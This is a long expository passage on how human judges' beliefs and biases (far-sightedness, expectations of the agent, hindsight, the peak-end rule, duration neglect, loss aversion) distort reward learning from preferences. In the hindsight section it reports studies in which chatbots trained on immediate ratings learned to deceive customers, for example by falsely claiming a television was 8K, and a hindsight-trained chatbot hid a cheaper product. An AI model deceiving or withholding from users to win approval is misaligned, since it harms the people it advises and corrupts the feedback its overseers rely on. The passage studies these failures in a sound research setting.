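Suppose segment A leaves the delivery robot in a dead end worth 0, while B leaves it beside its next parcel, in a state worth 5. A judge who gives the end state a weight w scores A at 8 and B at 7 + 5w, so she prefers A only if w is below 0.2. With β = 1, she chooses A 73% of the time if she ignores the end state (w = 0). If she gives it full weight (w = 1), she scores B at 12 and chooses it 98% of the time.

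The weight and the forecast affect the score only through their product. One judge might agree that B's last state is worth 5 but give it a weight of 0.1. Another might give the future full weight but think this state is worth only 0.5, because she expects the robot to waste its good position. The first judge is myopic and the second is pessimistic about the robot, but both score B at 7.5 and so prefer A equally often in this comparison.

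### Separating goals from beliefs

A learner can recover the reward function without identifying which judge it has. Marklund and Van Roy fit two functions at once, a reward r for each step and a value V for each clip's last state. A state contributes to a clip's total through r when the clip passes through it and through V when the clip ends there. With enough varied clips, the learner can separate how much the judge likes a state for itself from how much she likes it for what she thinks it leads to.

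Their example is a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it taking one step to the left, and the other shows it taking two steps to the right, towards the treasure. Each step costs 1, so the partial returns are −1 and −2. Most people would prefer the clip that makes progress. But someone would prefer the step to the left if they believed that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right.

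A learner that uses a regret model, and has a correct model of the grid as one that doesn't wrap around, will infer a large reward on the left to explain why the judge approves of a move towards a dead end. A learner with the bootstrapped model can instead explain the approval by giving the left edge a high V, without changing the rewards.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. The judge's preferences between whole futures must follow some reward function, and she must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. Her picture of how the world works can be wrong, as long as she uses the same one for both clips and believes that a clip's effect eventually wears off. Then, if functions r and V together reproduce all her preferences between clips, r ranks futures as she does. In the proof, her beliefs only shift the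 reward at every step by the same amount, which can't change the ranking of futures that all go on for ever.

They tested the idea on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated judges, who both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner. One knew that the walls were solid. The other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the far side, and so valued all the corners highly. After about 15,000 comparisons of short clips, the learner recovered the same reward function from each judge, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned more slowly when the judges gave more weight to the future, and faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state. In that case the two values of V cancel, so researchers who can choose the pairs can remove the judge's forecast from the comparison.

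These simulated judges followed the learner's formula exactly, which people won't. The separation also fails for a judge who compares clips by regret and has false beliefs, because her mistakes then affect the score of every step, so the learner cannot collect them in V.

The more common mismatch is that the judge counts the value of the last state, while the learner assumes the judge adds up only the rewards within the clip. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that if each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, the learned reward is the judge's V, up to a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of V and the true reward. In both cases, the algorithm treats some means as ends. For example, it might reward a chess program for capturing the queen when the judge liked the capture only because it makes winning more likely.

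Giving a step even a little credit for what it leads to can be disastrous. Their example, recast for a delivery robot, has three states. The robot earns 0 per step at its base, where each step brings a 1 in 100 chance of an order. It then spends one step packing, which earns −1, and one step delivering, which earns 100, before it returns to base. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives packing +5 instead of −1, because judges saw that packing leads to deliveries. Full rounds then earn 105/102 = 1.03 per step under the learned reward, but packing forever earns 5 per step. The robot will therefore never deliver anything, and its true reward will be −1 per step, the worst possible.

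A completely myopic judge would have done no harm here, because she would have counted only the rewards in the clip, as the learner assumed, and packing would have kept its penalty of 1. The harm arose because the judge was far-sighted and the learner treated her as myopic.

### What the judge expects of the agent

The value of a last state depends on who will act from there. The usual definition of state value assumes that the agent acts well, but someone watching a clumsy robot may reasonably expect otherwise. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) puts this expectation into the preference model. Let π be the way the judge believes the agent will behave. She scores each action by its *advantage*:

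advantage of a in s = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

This is the negative of a single action's regret, except that both terms use the judge's forecast of the agent. She scores a clip by summing this quantity over its steps.

Suppose a robot can cross a narrow bridge or take a detour. The reward for crossing is 10 if the robot keeps its balance and −10 if it falls, and the reward for the detour is 2. A judge who thinks the robot will keep its balance with probability p expects a reward of 20p − 10 from the bridge, so she prefers a clip of the robot stepping onto the bridge only if p is above 0.6. A judge who puts p at 0.5 will prefer the detour. She wants the same things as a judge who puts p at 0.9, though her choice may look timid or short-sighted.

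It isn't obvious which forecast a judge should have. If the trained robot will cross safely nine times in ten, the pessimist's answers will teach it to avoid a good short cut. But a judge who imagines a perfect robot will teach it to take the short cut even if it will fall in at least half the time. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* sets a limit of δ/(1 − γ) on the resulting loss, where δ measures how far the judge's beliefs are from the ideal ones and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 100 times δ, so small differences in belief could lead to large losses in long tasks.

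The paper's human experiment used driving videos. The researchers primed one group to think the driving agent was safe and another to think it was unsafe, and left a third group unprimed. They recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group. The preferences of the two primed groups differed (p = 0.015), with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that, ignoring ties, two people drawn at random, one from each primed group, would differ in the typical direction about 65% of the time. The unprimed group did not differ significantly from either.

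So changing what people expect of the agent can change their verdicts. The effect is moderate, and it is unclear from the unprimed group's result what judges assume when told nothing. Instructions that describe a system as highly capable could therefore affect the learned reward.

### Feedback with hindsight

A chatbot's answers shape what the judge expects to happen, so if she rates the conversation as soon as it ends, the chatbot can earn a higher rating by raising her hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), propose to remove this incentive by showing judges what happened next before they rate the conversation. Letting real people live with bad advice would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a *world model* (a program that predicts what follows from an action) simulates the consequences.

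They define the *foresight value* of a conversation as the reward that the customer expects, given what she believes when it ends, and the *hindsight value* as the reward that the world model predicts. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by misleading the customer, but its claims can't change the hindsight value if the world model doesn't receive them as input.

Their theorem concerns how much of the aftermath a judge needs to see. Suppose she follows the Boltzmann model and sees N further steps. Then her probability of preferring one course of events to another lies within the range

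1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δ ± e))), with e = γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Δ is the difference in reward she would find if she could see everything, r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible step rewards, and e is the most the unseen steps could add or take away. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, e is 9 if she sees nothing further, 1.1 if she sees 20 more steps, and 0.1 if she sees 43. With γ = 0.99, she has to see almost 690 more steps before e falls to 0.1. A short look ahead is therefore enough only if the important consequences come soon.

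The experiments used chatbots that advise customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a customer chooses among three products and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a list of each product's price and eight features, some of which are unspecified. The customer has to ask the chatbot for this information. Her utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that fails her requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest product that meets her requirement divided by the price she paid, so the maximum is 1.

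The large language model Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the judge and the world model. As the judge, it compared pairs of conversations, and its verdicts were used to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Under immediate feedback, the judge's input was only the conversation. Under "partial hindsight", the input also included whether the purchase met the requirement. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

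The chatbots learned to deceive when trained on immediate feedback. In one test, the chatbot told the customer that the cheapest television was 8K, although its resolution was not stated. With immediate feedback and the standard training algorithm, PPO, Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. With partial hindsight, average satisfaction was 0.41 and average utility was 0.18.

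Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, half with each version. The participants asked a chatbot about products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and they could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
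|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a learner that relied on them would have learned almost no preference for the honest chatbot. This was because the customers lacked a fact that the chatbot had misstated, not because they were especially impatient. Once they had that fact, their ratings of the two versions differed clearly.

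### What simulated hindsight leaves unsolved

Hindsight covers only the option the customer chose. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model and told her that no other met her requirement. She bought it, and it did meet her requirement. Her utility by the study's measure was 770/950 = 0.81 rather than 1, but she could not learn from the dishwasher itself that a cheaper one would have met her requirement. "Oracle hindsight", in which the judge sees the details of every product, would expose the omission, but such complete information will be rare outside a simulation.

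Errors in the simulation are harder to assess. Liang and colleagues argue that they matter less than errors in a customer's forecast, because the chatbot can't induce them. When they replaced the large world model with the small chatbot's own model, utility dropped from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than −0.71. But the world model in this test only had to state whether a product had a certain feature. The theorem has no term for simulated outcomes that are wrong, and a consistent error would act as a systematic bias. If a world model wrongly predicts that refurbished televisions never break down, the chatbot will learn to recommend them without having deceived anyone.

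The simulated judge can also be wrong. To check theirs, Liang and colleagues had 30 people compare the chatbots in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model every time. This result is encouraging but still compatible with a disagreement rate of up to a quarter. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated users of coding assistants with five AI researchers. In the 357 cases where a researcher had corrected the assistant, the simulated user identified the preference behind the correction about 67% of the time.

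Judging in hindsight can also lead to outcome bias. The shopping task could not reveal this, because a product either had the feature or didn't, and the chatbot had the list. For investment or medical advice, a single simulated outcome would put the judge in the position of the readers who learned that the heart patient had died. Seeing many simulated outcomes of the same advice could show her the odds, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

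Real hindsight avoids the errors of a simulation but takes longer to collect. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation, then asks again when a related email suggests that they may have acted on it. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then heard from a colleague that the policy no longer existed.

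The fall in trust was only just significant (p = 0.045) and was the only significant change among the five ratings compared, so it could be a chance result. A related email also does not prove that anyone had acted on the advice. Some of the fall may come from asking participants again, since one said that the repeated surveys had drawn attention to how often the chatbot simply agreed.

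## The peak-end rule and duration neglect

A judge who sees what happened later has more information, but she still has to turn a series of moments into one verdict. The standard preference model assumes that she adds up how good each moment was. Psychologists who compared people's feelings during an experience with their verdicts afterwards found two ways in which the verdicts differ from that sum.

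Under the *peak-end rule*, a person's verdict on an experience depends mostly on its most intense moment (the peak) and its last. *Duration neglect* means that the length of the experience has little or no effect of its own on the verdict. Either can occur without the other. A judge who averages all the moments equally neglects duration but gives no special weight to the peak or the end. A judge who sums the moments and then adds a bonus for a strong finish favours good endings but still takes length into account.

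Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, compare two kinds of memory to a film and a set of snapshots. In a film, each scene counts for as long as it lasts. Snapshots don't record how long a scene lasted, and someone who looks through a few of them forms an average. Averaging can violate *temporal monotonicity*, the principle that an extra moment of pain should make an experience worse overall and an extra moment of pleasure should make it better. If people average, adding a mildly painful moment to a very painful experience will improve their overall judgement of it.

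### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would choose more pain over less. In the short trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most of them still found unpleasant, but less so. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Although the long trial contained the whole of the short one, 22 students (69%) chose the long one.

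The students also turned a knob during each trial to record their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. It then fell by 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds of the long trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial, but only five of the other 11 did. The peak-end rule predicts this difference, because a long trial in which discomfort doesn't fall has the same peak and end as the short one. In a repeat without the knob, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so the constant rating probably didn't cause the preference for it.

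Seventeen of the 32 students knew which trial was longer, nine reported no difference, and six thought the long trial was the shorter one. One student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people had the information about duration but did not use it. They also call choosing the long trial a mistake, because they doubt that anyone offered a towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep a hand in the water.

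The experiment is better evidence that people like improving endings than that they ignore duration. In *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) illustrate this with two series of pain ratings, 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4. Suppose someone judges each series by the sum of its ratings plus the final change. The shorter series scores 15 + 3 = 18 and the longer one 19 − 4 = 15, so the longer one seems less painful even though this person counts every extra minute of pain in full. The students' choices rule out a plain sum but fit many other rules, including some that are sensitive to duration.

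### Judging someone else's discomfort

The students had felt the pain themselves, whereas someone who judges clips is an onlooker. Varey and Kahneman (1992) studied onlookers by giving people series of discomfort ratings, from 0 to 10, that another person had supposedly made every five minutes during an unpleasant episode, such as listening to a loud drill. The episodes lasted 15 to 35 minutes. According to a reanalysis that Fredrickson and Kahneman report, the peak and final ratings together accounted for 94% of the variance in people's judgements of the whole episode, and adding duration accounted for only 3% more. People also judged the series 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8.

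Of the early experiments, this one is closest to reward learning, because an onlooker considers a series of values and gives one verdict. But the onlookers read the values as numbers, while a judge of clips has to work out how good each moment was. The series were also very short. A 15-minute episode had three ratings, and in the series 2-5-8 the last rating is also the peak. With so few ratings, the peak and the end would very likely predict the verdict well.

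Redelmeier and Kahneman had patients rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, which took between 4 and 69 minutes. The doctor and nurse, who didn't see these ratings, then judged how much discomfort the patient had felt overall. Kahneman and colleagues report that the worst and final moments dominated these judgements too, and that the judgements were unrelated to the procedure's length. This is a useful check because the lengths varied widely and the doctors and nurses watched the events instead of reading about them. However, they were judging pain, not how well someone had done a task.

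Fredrickson and Kahneman had 32 students watch film clips without a plot, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some disgusting (an amputation). Each clip had a short version and one about three times as long. On a scale from 0 to 100, students rated the pleasant clips 50 on average in the short version and 53 in the long one. The difference was small partly because a pleasant clip can become tedious. At the end of a clip of a puppy playing with a flower, viewers rated their feelings 1.7 on a scale from −7 to 7 when it lasted 33 seconds, but −0.2 when it lasted 100 seconds, and their overall rating fell from 34 to 30. Changes of this kind explained the whole effect of duration. Viewers rated their own pleasure, so they might also have given a low rating to a long, tedious clip of excellent work.

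### What peaks and ends add to the average

The evidence for the peak-end rule is now extensive. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* They found an average correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between how people felt at the peak and end of an experience and how they later judged it. The first moment, the least intense moment and the overall trend had weaker effects, and duration had essentially no effect.

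However, the average of all the moments predicted verdicts about as well as the peak and end did. An experience with a high peak and a good ending usually has a high average too, so we would expect verdicts to correlate strongly with the peak and end even if people simply averaged the moments. A stricter test is whether the peak and end improve a prediction that already includes the average.

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, tested the peak-end rule with 1,889 people, who reported how happy they felt several times a day for four weeks. The average of these reports explained 45.7% of the variance in how happy people later said they were in general. Adding each person's highest and last report raised this to 48.1%. When people instead estimated their own average answer, adding those two reports raised the figure from 54.9% to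 55.1%, which was not significant. The researchers tested 18 effects in total, using three questions and defining peaks and ends as single reports, whole days or whole weeks, and 10 of the effects were significant.

Scharbert and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which neither peaks nor ends added anything to the average. Those studies were small, mostly with fewer than 80 people, and could easily have missed effects of this size. So the peak and end probably have a small influence on how people remember everyday life, and that influence depends on the question.

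The rule seems to fit whole days even less well. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes a study of three national samples in which the best predictor of how people rated a day was their average feeling, weighted by how long each part of the day lasted. People largely ignored how the day ended. The paper also notes that the evidence for the rule is weaker when feelings are mild, and that the influence of peaks and ends fades about three to seven weeks after an experience.

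By contrast, *Mental effort and discomfort* found that in a short, demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how much effort people remembered, but the total did not. Such a mixture seems more plausible than the pure peak-end rule. People may start from roughly the average and adjust towards the peak and the end, adjusting more for short, intense episodes. Clips of a robot are short, and people judge them immediately, but few are as intense as a colonoscopy.

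### Scoring a segment by its peak and end

To apply the pure rule to a segment, let the peak be the step reward furthest from zero and the end be the last step reward. Then:

peak-end score = (peak + end) / 2

Under the peak-end rule, a segment's score is the average of its highest and last rewards. Segment A, with rewards (2, 2, 2, 2), scores (2 + 2)/2 = 2, and segment B, with rewards (0, 6, −2, 3), scores (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5. With β = 1, a judge who follows this rule prefers B 92% of the time, whereas a judge who adds up the rewards prefers A 73% of the time. A learner that assumes the first judge is adding up rewards will infer that B's total is higher by 2.5, although A's is higher by 1.

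The definition of the peak matters when a segment contains both good and bad moments. If a judge takes the worst moment as the peak, B's peak is the broken flowerpot, its score is (−2 + 3)/2 = 0.5, and she prefers A 82% of the time. We can't tell from the cold-water experiment which definition people use, because every moment of it was unpleasant. The judge may also value one brilliant move more than steady progress, in which case her score reflects her values rather than an error.

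The table compares this rule with three others. It includes a version of A that repeats its four steps, giving eight steps with a reward of 2 each.

| Evaluation rule | A | A, twice as long | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Peak-end | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Sum plus final change | 8 | 16 | 12 |

Doubling the length of A doubles its sum but leaves its average and its peak-end score unchanged. Ariely and Loewenstein use the last rule in their argument. B's reward rises from −2 to 3 at the last step, so B scores 7 + 5 = 12.

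### Why clips of equal length hide duration neglect

If every clip has four steps, the average reward is always a quarter of the sum, so a judge who averages the rewards ranks the clips in the same order as a judge who adds them. The differences between the averaging judge's scores are four times smaller, but if her β is four times larger, she also gives the same answers with the same probabilities. No amount of data from four-step clips could then distinguish the two judges.

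The peak-end judge stands out in such data because she prefers B to A. But the judge who adds up the rewards and the final change also prefers B to A, although she counts length in full. The two can be told apart by comparing B with the longer version of A. The judge who adds prefers the longer A, which she scores at 16 against 12 for B, while the peak-end judge still prefers B 92% of the time.

A cleaner test would use clips in which every step has the same reward, so that the peak, end and average rewards don't depend on the clip's length. Suppose a robot wanders for four steps in one clip and eight in the other, with a reward of −1 per step. With β = 1, a judge who adds up the rewards prefers the shorter clip 98% of the time, while a judge who neglects duration is indifferent. The robot should start and finish in equally good positions in both clips, or a judge who considers what comes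 next will have another reason to prefer one of them.

Suppose a learner assumes that judges add up the rewards in each clip, and the judges split evenly between these two clips. The reward r for each step of wandering must then satisfy 4r = 8r, so r = 0. The learner therefore infers no penalty for wandering, and a robot trained on that reward isn't rewarded for finishing sooner.

Comparing clips of different lengths can help find the zero point of the rewards, which can't be found by comparing clips of equal length, but this depends on how the judge combines the step rewards. If she adds them, then raising every step reward by 5 raises the score of an eight-step clip by 40 and that of a four-step clip by only 20, which changes the predicted choices. If she averages them, both scores rise by 5 and the predicted choices stay the same. Data from a judge who neglects duration therefore can't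 show whether a robot should finish its task quickly or put off finishing it, however much the clips vary in length.

Judges may not ignore length in such a test. Ariely and Loewenstein argue that people often leave duration out of a *rating* for good reason. A colleague who asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was probably wants to know whether to go, so you would mislead them by calling it wonderful because you spent two weeks there having slightly better days than usual. You might still give full weight to duration when choosing between two trips. In four parallel studies, they found that people paid more attention to duration when the response method depended less on such conventions or on people's own standard of comparison.

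Their review of earlier experiments also includes some in which duration mattered. In one, duration affected people's judgements of annoying sounds more when they also had to estimate it. In another, people rated longer unpleasant sounds as worse, but the extra duration made about the same difference at any loudness. If judges of clips behave like this, ten extra seconds will lower their rating of a robot by about the same amount whether it spends them doing serious damage or dawdling. A test of duration neglect should therefore vary the size of the step reward as well as the number of steps.

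Duration neglect can persist even when people compare two options, as in the cold-water experiment, where most people chose the longer trial. It may still be a bigger worry for star ratings than for the comparisons usually used in RLHF, because choosing between two clips should draw more attention to length than rating one at a time.

### From felt pain to watched behaviour

Applying these findings to clips of a machine's behaviour requires several further assumptions, some of which Bewley and Lecue (2022) discuss in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. They point out that researchers sum rewards because the mathematics is convenient, and that summing implies that the judge assesses every step separately and adds without error. They expect the peak-end rule to matter more for videos than for still pictures such as line plots. A video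 takes time to watch, so its later and more intense moments are easier to remember.

In their experiments, Bewley and Lecue showed two short videos side by side, let them loop and set no time limit. They hoped this would partly reduce the peak-end effect, but they did not measure whether it did. Replaying the videos should help if the bias comes from forgetting. But Varey and Kahneman's onlookers had only a few numbers to consider, and most students in the cold-water experiment remembered which trial was longer. Both groups seem to have weighed the moments unequally even though they had little to forget, and replaying a clip would not necessarily change that. Looping may even make duration neglect worse, because a four-second clip and an eight-second clip both keep playing for as long as the judge watches.

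It is also unclear whether judges treat the end of a clip as an ending. Fredrickson (1991) had people talk to a new acquaintance for several hours. Among those who thought the last conversation would be their final one, ratings of the whole relationship closely matched how they had felt during that conversation. Among those who expected to continue on another day, there was no such match. Judges might likewise give a clip's last frame a lot of weight if they see the clip as a complete attempt, but no special weight if they see it as an excerpt from something longer. If so, a sentence in the instructions saying which it is could change the size of the bias.

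In many tasks, the ending deserves extra weight. A robot that carries a cup smoothly across a room but drops it beside the shelf has failed. In the study by Knox and colleagues, subjects cared where the van was at the end of a clip, because a good position can lead to better results later. Such a judge may appear to follow the peak-end rule, but a learner can model her judgements with the bootstrapped return, without assuming a psychological bias.

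Reordering the rewards would help to distinguish a peak-end judge from one who adds up the rewards. Suppose one clip has rewards (3, 1, 1, 1), another has (1, 1, 1, 3), and both start in the same state and finish in the same state. A judge who adds up the rewards is indifferent between them, even if they also count the value of the last state. The peak-end judge scores the clips at 2 and 3 and, with β = 1, prefers the second 73% of the time. A preference for the second clip would suggest a bias towards endings, or at least a preference for improvement.

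Onlookers can judge pain by its peak and end without feeling it, as the doctors and nurses did, but those onlookers were estimating a patient's real discomfort. A clip of a robot arm contains no discomfort to estimate, so "intense" has to mean something else, perhaps surprising or dramatic. The most dramatic step needn't be the one with the largest reward. For example, quietly pressing the wrong switch may do a lot of harm but attract less attention than a wild, harmless wave of the arm. A learning algorithm that assumes judges focus on the peak reward could therefore give the most weight to the wrong steps, even if judges do concentrate on a few moments.

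### Learning which steps count

A more flexible preference model gives each step reward r_t a weight w_t:

weighted score = Σ w_t r_t

The plain sum gives every step a weight of 1. The peak-end rule gives a weight of ½ to the peak and ½ to the end, or 1 to a single step that is both. The learner can't infer these weights from a verdict on a whole clip, so it needs another source for them.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take them from an expert's demonstration of the task. They cite psychological evidence that people judge by a few decisive moments, and assume that those are the moments that most resemble what an expert does. If d_t is the distance between step t and the most similar step in the demonstration, then:

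w_t = exp(−d_t/τ) / Σ exp(−d/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the steps of the clip. A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the most expert-like step, and a large τ makes the weights almost equal.

Suppose the four steps of segment B have distances 2, 0, 3 and 1, because an expert would take the same short cut but would never hit the flowerpot. With τ = 1, the weights are 9%, 64%, 3% and 24%, and B scores 4.5, which happens to match its peak-end score. The flowerpot hardly counts, which seems a serious weakness, because blunders tend to be unlike anything an expert does and a judge may well have rejected a clip because of one. The weights also add up to one in every clip, so the score is a weighted average and the model has duration neglect built in.

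In simulation, a robot trained with the method on 200 simulated comparisons and one demonstration closed a box in 41% of attempts, against 2% with the standard unweighted model. Gao and colleagues also collected 200 comparisons from experienced human annotators for each of two tasks. With these comparisons, the robot succeeded in 56% of attempts at closing the box and 70% at a sweeping task, while the better of two rival methods succeeded in 19% and 40%.

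The human results show that the method can learn from real comparisons, but not that the annotators weighted the steps according to the formula. Gao and colleagues left the standard model out of this test, and their method also gets extra information about the task from the demonstration, which could explain much of its success. A direct test would check whether the formula's weights predict new human choices better than equal weights do.

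*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) offers a more general approach. Its learner keeps a hidden memory of the episode so far, and the reward for a step can depend on that memory. For example, a memory of the highest reward so far would let the learner represent a judge who cares about peaks. The paper suggests using this approach to learn from customers' star ratings of a holiday planner, where the ratings may reflect an unknown mixture of biases. It does not test this on real ratings.

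Another option is to ask people about fewer moments. *PREFAB* (2026), a paper on people labelling their own emotions over time, uses the influence of peaks and endings to justify collecting labels only around these turning points. This saves effort, but it can't show whether the moments in between would have mattered.

### When people step in

People supervising a robot can also interrupt and correct it, and the timing is a kind of judgement. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used this timing to test a model inspired by the peak-end rule. Their data were 876 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects.

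Under the *peak-and-drop* model, the value a person sees in the robot's behaviour rises to a peak, then falls until they interrupt. The learner can't observe the peak, so it alternates between estimating when the peak occurred in each episode and fitting a value function to those estimates. In a simpler model, the value falls steadily from the start until the interruption.

The simpler model, steady decline, did better than peak-and-drop on both of Wang and Fitzgerald's tests. When the learner predicted how long before a person stepped in, its average error was 0.94 seconds with steady decline and 1.11 seconds with peak-and-drop. When it inferred the person's goal, the error scores were 0.16 and 0.24 respectively, though the margins of error overlapped slightly.

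These are real human judgements, but they provide only weak evidence against the peak-end rule. The rule describes how people judge something after it has finished, while Wang and Fitzgerald's models describe how someone's opinion changes from moment to moment before they interrupt. A person could see a robot's performance decline steadily and still remember it afterwards by its best and last moments.

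### A similar bias in reinforcement learners

Reinforcement learning can produce a bias towards peaks without any human judge. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (June 2026), Veselý, Todorov and colleagues gave a small neural network two ten-step paths to evaluate. The steady path had a reward of 2 at every step, and the other had 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and 0 at the rest. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the other 12.81, but under some settings the network valued the path with the peak more highly.

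This happened because the network adjusted its estimates after each step in proportion to the error in its reward prediction. A technique called *eligibility traces* passes part of each error back to earlier steps, so that the network can learn which of them led to the reward. The reward of 10 produced a very large error, and the adjustment outweighed many small ones from the steady path. The effect occurred when the traces were of medium length, and disappeared when Veselý and colleagues used a training method that scales down unusually large adjustments.

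The human peak-end rule may have a similar origin, in a brain that learns from errors without scaling them down. This is still speculation, because the experiment used one tiny network and one artificial task, and no human judgements. The network was also predicting future rewards, whereas people who follow the peak-end rule are judging past experiences.

The result matters for detecting human bias in a trained system. A robot could come to prefer paths with a spectacular moment even if its reward function were correct. To find out whether the judges caused this preference, researchers would have to examine the learned rewards as well as the robot's behaviour.

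## Loss aversion and distorted probabilities

A judge may also give bad moments more weight than good ones of the same size, wherever they fall in a clip. *Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes this tendency in people's choices between gambles. According to the theory, people see outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and give too much weight to small chances.

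### The parts of prospect theory

Let x be an outcome minus the reference point, so that gains are positive and losses negative. The *value function* turns x into how good or bad it seems:

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

If α is below 1, each extra unit matters less than the one before. A loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain, where λ is the *loss aversion coefficient*. In their 1992 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman found medians of α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With those values, a gain of 10 is worth 7.6 and a loss of 10 is worth −17.1.

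The theory also replaces each probability p with a weight. One common formula is:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. At γ = 0.69, a 1% chance gets a weight of 5.7%, a 50% chance gets 46%, and a 99% chance gets 96%.

The 1992 version, *cumulative prospect theory*, applies this formula to the chance of an outcome at least as bad as a given loss, or at least as good as a given gain. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of a crash and a 1% chance of a graze. The crash is the worst outcome, so its weight is w(1%) = 5.7%. The chance of a graze or worse is 2%, so the graze's weight is w(2%) − w(1%) = 7.7% − 5.7% = 2.0%. In this theory, people therefore overweight extreme outcomes more than other unlikely ones. The value of an option is the sum, over all its outcomes, of v(x) times the outcome's weight.

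### Risk aversion and dislike of harm

Someone is *risk-averse* if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. People can be risk-averse even when every outcome is a gain. With α = 0.88, a sure gain of 20 is worth 13.96 and an even chance of gaining 14 or 26 is worth 13.89, whatever λ is. Loss aversion affects choices when a gamble mixes gains and losses. With λ = 2 and α = 1, an even chance of winning or losing 6 is worth 3 − 6 = −3, so a loss-averse person turns it down.

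Small bets are the best place to look for loss aversion. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, point out that ordinary risk aversion, in which money matters less as one gets richer, can't easily explain why anyone would refuse a small bet. Someone who refused small bets for that reason would have to be absurdly cautious about large ones.

Loss aversion also differs from a plain dislike of harm because it depends on a reference point, such as what the judge expected. Suppose a robot delivers eight parcels in a day. A judge who expected ten sees a loss of two, and one who expected six sees a gain of two. With λ = 2 and α = 1, they value the same day at −4 and +2. A judge who simply dislikes broken flowerpots dislikes them equally whatever she expected. But as long as the reference point does not change, her choices look the same as those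 of a loss-averse judge who dislikes broken flowerpots half as much before λ doubles the loss.

### How large is loss aversion?

The figure of 2.25 comes from 25 graduate students at elite American universities, whose choices had no effect on what they were paid. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.82 and 2.10. In 2018, Walasek and colleagues obtained a lower value, 1.31, from 19 estimates, only six of which showed significant loss aversion.

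One reason for the gap is the choice of studies. Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments with mixed gambles whose original data they could get, and fitted the same model to all of them. Brown and colleagues used estimates as reported, from surveys, stock markets and game shows as well as laboratory experiments.

Estimates of λ also depend on how researchers average across participants, because λ can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. Someone who counts losses double (λ = 2) and someone who counts gains double (λ = 0.5) have equal and opposite biases, but their mean λ is 1.25. In the 85 cases where Brown and colleagues found both a mean and a median across participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71.

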